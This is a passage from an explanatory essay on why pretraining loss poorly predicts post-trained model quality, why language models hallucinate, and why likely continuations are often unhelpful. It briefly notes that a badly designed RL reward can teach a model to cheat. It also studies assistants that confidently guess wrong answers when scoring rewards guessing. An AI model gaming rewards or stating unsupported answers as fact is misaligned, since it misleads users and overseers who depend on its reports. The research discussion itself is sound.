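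These conditions were narrow. The text was artificial, and the models were close to the entropy floor, which Liu and colleagues noted was computationally infeasible to reach on real text. Later researchers found similar gaps in other settings. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that were pretrained identically except for their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Pretraining loss explained about 17% of the variation in how well the models generalised after fine-tuning. Only 15 models generalised well, and two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as would be expected by chance.

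Developers can also lower a base model's loss in ways that make the model worse after post-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives an example involving weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. A one-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two models with higher losses did noticeably better than the first. The difference between 2.609 and 2.706 is more than three times the gap that the scaling formula gives between Chinchilla and Gopher. Across all the models in the study, though, those with a lower loss tended to have better results after fine-tuning.

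The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, poses a similar problem. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining because this lowers the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues against this practice. Models whose learning rate had decayed further generally had lower losses, but they did not necessarily perform better after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of post-training that uses next-token prediction on chosen example answers.

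### Longer pretraining and fragile models

Training for longer is the most common way to lower the loss, but it can make a model worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same post-training to different checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to three trillion tokens. But after SFT on a set of conversations, the three-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it fell to the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

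Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, and explain it with two opposing trends. Fine-tuning moves the parameters, which damages some of what the model learned before. In their experiments, a change of a given size did more damage to models that had trained for longer. The loss on general text after fine-tuning is therefore

loss after fine-tuning = loss of the base model + damage from fine-tuning

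and with more pretraining the first term falls while the second rises. Early on, the first term falls faster, so more pretraining helps. Past some point the damage grows faster, and more pretraining hurts. Larger changes to the parameters bring that point forward.

To test this without the complications of fine-tuning, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity. This experiment also removed a weakness of the OLMo comparison, whose checkpoints came from a single run and so had different learning rates.

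Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to three trillion tokens. But that model may not have trained for long enough to show it, since it was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Developers do train larger models at ratios between these two. Meta, for example, trained Llama-3-8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

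The damage also depends on how the developer moves from one stage to the next. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues replied to the overtraining result in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026). They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints again, but changed gradually from the pretraining objective to the fine-tuning one. This reduced the harm, as did mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. On one of the two instruction datasets, the best result came from the final checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model in which, contrary to the overtraining result, more pretraining data improves results after SFT and makes them less sensitive to wrong labels. Overtraining looks like a real risk of a particular training recipe, but developers can probably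 avoid it.

Developers can turn the noise experiment into a low-compute test to run alongside the loss. They shift every weight matrix in a random direction by, say, 2% of its size, and measure how much the loss rises. A small rise means that the model sits in a flat region, which Liu and colleagues had found useful. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) applies the test to models of 30 to 600 million parameters trained with Muon or AdamW, two optimisers (algorithms that turn prediction errors into parameter updates). Muon reached a lower pretraining loss, but beyond a certain amount of pretraining data the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning. Unlike the loss, robustness to noise tracked this reversal.

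Developers can also aim for flatness directly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares three methods: using an optimiser designed to find flat regions, using a larger learning rate, and reducing the learning rate over a shorter period at the end of training. In models of 20 to 150 million parameters, all three consistently improved performance after post-training. These models are very small, and it is too early to say how much a frontier developer would gain.

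### What the last pretraining data leaves behind

Robustness to noise is a general property, but a model can also be fragile in one behaviour and not in another. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from one checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B that had seen 49 billion tokens and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different source:

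- general web text
- web text selected with another filter
- writing about how AI models should behave
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability, so a developer looking at those scores would have treated the six as interchangeable.

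The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferences were about helpfulness, and all six models became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The web-text model's refusal rate fell more than the safety-text model's, by an average of 32 points across three tests compared with 24. The gap was largest on XSTest, where the rates fell by 52 and 36 points respectively.

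Reinforcement learning (RL) produced the same divergence. Lu and colleagues rewarded both models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web-text model's refusal rate fell by 17 points and the safety-text model's by 6.

The order of the training data mattered. Two further copies trained on the same filtered web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. Under DPO, the copy that trained on the safety text last lost 35 points on XSTest, while the copy that trained on it first lost 51. Familiarity with the wording of refusals doesn't seem to explain the protection, since the writing about AI behaviour contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent benefit.

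But the protection shrank from 9 points to about half a point when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint that had already trained on four trillion. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests and lost about 0.9 points of general ability. The researchers matched the models on their scores after SFT, not on pretraining loss, so their experiment shows that benchmark scores, like pretraining loss, don't measure what a model will lose when it trains on something else.

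### Coverage

Loss can also miss differences in what a model could do with more attempts. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a problem with a probability of 0.01. It will nearly always fail on the first try. But the chance that at least one of N independent answers is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N

and with p = 0.01 and N = 100 this is 63%. With p = 0.0001 it is only 1%. In both cases the model looks useless on a test that allows one answer.

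Pass@k measures this ability as the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Testers usually draw more than k answers to get a stable estimate. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the estimate for each problem as the fraction of all possible sets of k drawn answers that include at least one correct answer. If one answer out of ten is correct, pass@5 is 50%, because half of the possible sets of five include it.

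Best-of-N sampling uses this to get better answers. A program draws N answers, scores them and returns the best. Similarly, RL can make a good answer more likely only if the model sometimes produces one. (Whether RL can also create new abilities is a separate dispute.) Coverage is how reliably a model gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made the idea precise. Let P(y|x) be the probability of a response y to a prompt x in the training data, and Q(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

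Cov_N(P‖Q) = Pr[ P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ≥ N ]

where y is a response drawn from the data. It is the share of the data's responses that the model underrates by a factor of N or more, so despite the name, lower is better. Chen and colleagues proved that the shortfall of best-of-N sampling, compared with a reference source of answers, is roughly the coverage profile measured against that source. The intuition is simple. If a model gives a response a hundredth of the probability that the source does, a program has to draw about a hundred times as many samples to find it.

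The same ratio connects coverage to loss. The KL divergence, which is the part of the loss that training can remove, is the average of ln(P/Q) over the data's responses. The coverage profile is the chance that ln(P/Q) is at least ln N. One is the mean of a distribution and the other measures its tail, and they can rank models differently, as with these two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
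| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses underrated | all, by a factor of 7.4 | 10%, by a factor of 22,000 |
| KL divergence | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss because it predicts 90% of responses perfectly. But drawing about seven times as many samples makes up for all of model A's errors, while model B has practically no chance of producing the other 10% of responses.

A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. For any N of at least e (about 2.7), Chen and colleagues showed that

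Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

But this KL divergence covers the whole response and generally grows with its length. Under the corrected scaling formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.156 nats per token above the entropy floor, or 156 nats over a thousand-token response. The bound then guarantees nothing until N exceeds roughly 10⁶⁸.

Chen and colleagues trained models on an artificial graph-reasoning task for which they could calculate both KL divergence and coverage. KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage could get worse. The two predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence then did not have the best pass@N. When they made the sequences longer, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to their length, while coverage stayed the same.

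### Why next-token prediction still tends towards coverage

Chen and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token prediction, favours good coverage even where the KL divergence is large. This may explain why pretrained models respond well to repeated sampling and RL, even though loss can be a poor guide to coverage.

An event that occurs once in a thousand responses has a 61% chance of never appearing in a training set of 500 examples. If it never appears, the model that fits the data best gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence, a mean, infinite. The coverage profile measures the tail instead, and it is only 0.1% because the model fails on just one response in a thousand.

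Larger gaps tend not to survive training, because the logarithm in the loss penalises them so heavily. Here is a simplified version of the argument. Suppose that a model underrates at least a share c of responses by a factor of N or more. The probability that it nonetheless fits n independent training examples at least as well as the true distribution is at most

[1 − c (1/2 − 1/√N)]ⁿ

With c = 10% and N = 100, the expression in square brackets is 0.96, and after 200 examples the probability is below 0.03%. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the responses. Training selects from a vast number of possible models, so a full proof also has to account for how many there are. Chen and colleagues do this in their theorem for general classes of models, and show that coverage improves faster with more data when N is larger.

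The theorem rests on the strong assumptions that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly and that training finds the parameters that fit the data best. Chen and colleagues could analyse a realistic training algorithm only for a simplified model with fixed features. Coverage in that model did depend on the length of the text, but rescaling the updates removed the dependence. The data must also contain good responses reasonably often. If one response in ten in the data is correct, the error of best-of-N is about ten times the coverage profile at N/10. If none is correct, we can't use coverage of the data to predict performance on the task. The link between coverage and RL is less well understood than the link with best-of-N, which is a theorem.

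### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers can't calculate the coverage profile on real text, because they don't know P. They can measure pass@k on problems with checkable answers, and several recent experiments suggest that a single score is a bad substitute. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the sharpest comparison, between two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model taken 462 and 839 billion tokens into training. Both scored 3.5% on mathematical word problems. After RL that rewarded correct answers, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best from the later one reached 55%.

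The problem continues after SFT. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied GRPO, an RL method that draws a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If an answer is correct with probability p and the group has g answers, the expected variance of the rewards within the group is

p (1 − p) (g − 1) / g

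When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards have no variance, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Long SFT can cause this by concentrating a model's probability on a few answers. In a three-billion-parameter coding model, the best pass@10 reached during RL fell from 0.806 to 0.481 as the preceding SFT grew longer, even though the single-answer score before RL had risen.

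*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a practical response to this, which was to choose the starting point for RL by watching pass@k and answer length during SFT. The researchers then compared checkpoints from epochs 1, 8 and 16 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). RL collapsed when it started from epoch 1 or epoch 16, even though the epoch 16 checkpoint had a higher single-answer score than the epoch 8 one.

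Pass@k requires sampling many answers, and it doesn't help on tasks so hard that no candidate ever succeeds. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoided sampling by recording each model's next-token predictions on expert solutions. They computed 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, with different weights for rare or uncertain tokens. They tested this on 18 reasoning models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. For each pair of benchmarks, they chose how to combine the statistics using only the other four.

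The table shows how well each method ranked the models, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking:

| Measure | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

Patel and colleagues show that general loss is a poor way to choose among finished models from different developers. The 0.36 doesn't test the close link between loss and ability that holds among models trained on the same data, because the 18 models come from six families with different training data. All 18 had also already been through post-training, so their loss on web text reflects more than their pretraining. The paper's method also needs some models' benchmark scores on other tasks before it can predict anything.

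In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of predicting a finished model's performance from its base model. They studied coding agents, which fix software by reading files, editing them and running tests over many steps. Pass@k doesn't work here because base models can't reliably write commands in the required format, so they score near zero however much they know about programming. Older coding tests don't work well either. The base models' ranking on HumanEval, which tests the writing of single functions, had a correlation of −0.39 with the ranking of the finished agents.

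The team, mostly at NVIDIA, recorded successful repairs by strong agents and ran the software's tests after every change to the code to find the first step at which they passed, which the team called the decisive step. They then gave each base model everything before that step and checked how much probability it gave to the successful action, whether it could pick that action out from failed alternatives, and whether it could produce a working fix in 16 attempts. Across ten pairs of base models and finished agents, these three measures had correlations of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.99 with the agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software. The sample is small, and the models differed widely in size and origin, which makes them easier to rank than ten similar checkpoints.

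The measure that reached 0.96 is ordinary next-token loss, in bits per byte, on the text of one action. When Yu and colleagues averaged it over every step of the repair, the correlation fell to 0.92 and the measure ranked two pairs of models in the wrong order. So loss can predict the results of post-training very well if developers measure it on the tokens that decide a task.

Which loss to measure and what it leaves out have recently become policy questions. OpenAI has published its base models' losses on unseen code, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these losses as evidence that pretraining is still improving. The Chinese technology account 极客慢生活 (2026) reports in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* that OpenAI has also proposed using pretraining loss as a speed limit for the industry. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and first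 author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, objected on December 4, 2026, that such a limit would miss the risks from RL.

Figures from Anthropic support the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have pretraining losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137. A rule against pretraining losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It could also push developers to shift effort to RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. The loss is still somewhat informative, since GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, but it doesn't reflect the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

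## Why does a good predictor of text state falsehoods?

Pretraining loss doesn't measure whether a model's statements are true. A model that predicts text well can repeat mistakes that people often write, like calling Sydney the capital of Australia. Correcting the training text would help with these mistakes, but even a model trained only on true sentences can make up details it never learned. Researchers call a language model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations, although they disagree about exactly what the word covers.

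### Repeating common mistakes

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat people's mistakes. The paper contrasts two wrong answers by GPT-3. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 (the product is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, as people often write. The paper calls the mirror answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely under the training distribution. A better predictor should make fewer multiplication mistakes, but it may produce more imitative falsehoods.

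The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they added 380 more without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because "No comment" passes that standard, they also scored whether each answer was informative.

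| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person with internet access | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| Best model (largest GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness) | 58% | 21% | 42% |

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Some small models may have looked truthful only because they were vague. The smallest GPT-3, for instance, answered the mirror question by explaining that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give vague answers.

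The researchers had picked many of the questions to make GPT-3 fail, so odd wording, rather than imitation, could have caused the false answers. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on the trivia. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones on the original questions, although the researchers had not filtered the questions against them. Imitation is therefore the most likely explanation for many of the false answers.

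*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published in 2025 by the benchmark's creators, reports that scores now seem to improve with size even among base models. It leaves open whether this holds when models write their own answers. Base models still did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability. The reason for the reversal is unclear. Better predictors may be better at recognising contexts in which writers answer accurately, and newer training text may include discussions of the test itself.

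TruthfulQA is now a weak test of truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was a good guess. The creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably already close to human performance on that version.

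Even in the new version, the style of an answer can help reveal whether it is true. According to *Judging by the cover* (2026), 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A classifier that used only six features of style, such as negation, hedging and length, told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Removing the pairs that style gave away most clearly left 476 of 790 pairs and brought the classifier close to chance. The ranking of 14 open models stayed mostly the same, which suggests that they had not relied much on these cues.

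### Making up details

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. No popular misconception explains these answers, and the paper proves that base models should make errors like this even if their training text contains no errors.

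The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text comes only from V. "I don't know" counts as valid. The error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from the model is in E.

Now consider a separate task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is it valid?". Half the time the task presents a text from the training distribution, and half the time it presents an error picked uniformly at random from E. The classifier has to say which it is. Any language model can serve as this classifier by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is how often this classifier is wrong, then

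err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, and it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from the two ways in which the classifier can be wrong:

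- **It accepts an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification task. But the model gives an accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- **It rejects valid text.** Suppose that the valid texts it rejects make up 10% of the training distribution, and therefore 5% of the classification task. If δ is zero, the model also puts 10% of its probability on texts below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that can be on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is on errors.

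If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model has no information to distinguish the one right date from the 364 wrong ones. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. Since the classifier accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so err_iiv is low and the bound allows a low error rate.

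Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact that was not in its training text. They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about birthdays that the text does not contain. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The unavoidable errors are about people whose birthdays are missing from the text, since a model can in principle memorise a birthday that it has seen once.

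The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of facts seen once, |E| is the number of wrong answers per question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays with sr = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is 8% with one million examples and about 18% with 100 million, and it approaches 20% as N grows. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can get close to this error rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

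These results assume that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of most knowledge. Models also make errors that the count of rare facts doesn't predict. Many published works appear on several web pages, but models have often invented references, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, which reads the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, answered 2 or 3. A related model that first spelled the word out correctly answered 1.

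### What the loss calibrates

The bound matters only if δ, which measures the gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events occur, is small. Training on next-token prediction tends to make it small. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gives some group of texts too much total probability, scaling down that group's probabilities lowers the loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such rescaling helps, so δ is zero.

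But the model predicts which token comes next, not whether a statement is true. The ideal predictor that gives "Sydney" 30% is perfectly calibrated about the text. If the text contains no errors, a probability of 1/365 for each date is also a reasonable estimate of the truth. A program then draws one of the dates, and the resulting sentence reads just like one about Einstein's birthday, so the reader can't tell that the model gave the date a probability of 0.3%.

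A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so the argument has to explain why training doesn't produce one. Suppose that half of the texts about a certain kind of person give the birthday and half say that it is unknown. Here are three imaginary models that have no idea of the date and spread their remaining probability evenly over 365 days:

| Share of "I don't know" | Expected loss | Error rate |
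| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.64 | 49.9% |
| 99% | 5.26 | 1.0% |
| 100% | infinite | 0% |

Training favours the first model, which makes up a date half the time. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would make the model produce them more often, but not specifically when it lacks the answer, because writers admit ignorance based on what they themselves know. A model that only recites its training text would avoid errors, but it can't predict new text. The ideal predictor would avoid them too, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

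### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for every language model, not just base models. In one proof, they number all models and all questions, and define the true answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so a model that always answers yes or no is wrong about infinitely many programs.

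Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The proofs don't rule this program out, because they treat any answer other than the true one as a hallucination, and the halting proof doesn't allow the model to abstain. The proofs do show that no model can answer everything correctly, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%. Whether a model has to state falsehoods depends on whether it can tell when to abstain.

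### Signals of uncertainty

Models often have usable information about when they are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger et al., 2026) reviews the evidence for this. One study it covers, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Other researchers have detected made-up answers by asking a model the same question several times. If a model has learned a date, it tends to repeat it, but if it is guessing, it tends to give different dates.

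Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple form of this on four assistants with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, it abstained. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers, with the wrong ones worked out from the published scores:

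| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 points of wrong answers but also seven points of right ones. So for many of its false answers, the model had some way to detect that it lacked the right one. But as Müller and colleagues note, methods of this kind miss errors that a model makes consistently, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may well repeat it every time.

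### Tests that reward guessing

Models can often detect their own uncertainty, but they still guess after post-training. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. They attribute this guessing to the way developers evaluate models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to help choose data, training methods and finished models. Of ten influential benchmarks that the researchers examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

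Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

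c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer that is 90% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should give it. One that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school exams. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the scoring rule. The model can then guess when wrong answers lose no points and hold back when they do, so caution no longer has to lower its accuracy score. When the researchers told both OpenAI models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. The consistency check had lowered the accuracy of all four larger models under the usual rules, but it raised their scores at every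 penalty when the models were told the rules.

The experiment shows that the scoring rule can decide whether a useful safeguard looks like an improvement. It doesn't show that developers would build more cautious models if benchmarks changed, or how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that grading answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess...". Post-training can also encourage falsehoods in other ways. Müller and colleagues point to evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and new scoring rules for factual tests would not change that preference.

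More direct evidence that rewards matter comes from *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The trade-off depended on the size of the reward, so a developer still has to decide how many right answers to give up to avoid a wrong one.

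### Calibration after post-training

Post-training can also weaken the link between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the version after RL was much less well calibrated. RL may cause this when it rewards only right answers. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. It is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time if it chooses between them in those proportions, but 60% of the time if it always chooses the first. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, even though the evidence for it is no stronger.

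Some loss of calibration is desirable. By the bound above, a model that makes no errors about unlearnable facts must have a large δ. Such a model outputs "I don't know" where the training text would give a date, which makes it a worse predictor of that text but a better source of information. Users need a different kind of calibration, in which the model's expressed confidence matches how often its answers are true.

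Assistants often fall short of that. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier findings that RL from human feedback can amplify overconfident language. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four assistants had negative scores without the consistency check when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points. The question included the penalty, yet they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

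### How often current models are wrong

Newer models still give many wrong answers on hard factual tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one called AA-Omniscience, which covers a range of economically relevant fields. Its main index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, on a scale from −100 to 100. Abstentions neither raise nor lower it. On a recent leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index of only 46. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

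The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. This rate can be misleading by itself. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. With only about a billion parameters, the model stores relatively few facts, so it probably got its low rate by declining to answer most of the questions.

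## Why is the likely continuation often not a helpful answer?

A base model can fail to help even when it has all the knowledge a task needs, because the text most likely to follow a request is often not a response to it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat formatting that normally marks a user's message. The model continued with closing brackets and a few lines of Python settings, as if the request were text stored in a programming notebook. Opus 4.6 is not a base model, but in the researchers' experience, post-trained models without chat formatting continue text much as base models do.

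Questions cause the same problem. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave several models mathematical and medical questions and had to filter out responses in which the model went on to write its own questions, which was particularly common with base models. Another question is a reasonable prediction, since on a worksheet "What is 15% of 80?" probably comes just before another percentage question.

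### A mixture of possible authors

A prompt rarely settles who wrote it or what kind of document it comes from. The best prediction is therefore an average over the possible authors:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(continuation | author, prompt)

A model with low enough loss will assign probabilities close to the result of this sum, even if it doesn't compute the sum explicitly.

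Suppose that experts, laypeople and jokers all write answers to a certain question online. The table shows how often a model that predicts them perfectly would answer correctly, first with no information about the author and then after a cue that is ten times as likely to appear in an expert's text as in anyone else's, such as a technical term:

| Author | Correct answers | Share of authors | Contribution | Share after cue | Contribution after cue |
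| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 52.6% | 50.0% |
| Laypeople | 60% | 60% | 36.0% | 31.6% | 18.9% |
| Jokers | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 15.8% | 0.8% |
| Total | | 100% | 47.0% | 100% | 69.7% |

The cue multiplies the experts' weight by ten, from 0.1 to 1.0, while the other two weights stay at 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.9, gives the new shares. Without the cue, the model answers correctly less than half the time, although it can predict exactly what an expert would write. For the model to answer correctly 90% of the time, the cue would have to multiply the experts' weight by 87.

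The wording of a question can affect how good a model's answer is. The blog Astral Codex Ten relays a story about a user who got a poor answer from an early GPT model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a good one. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with next-token prediction, because the second wording makes a clever answer a more likely continuation.

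### Why training covers every kind of continuation

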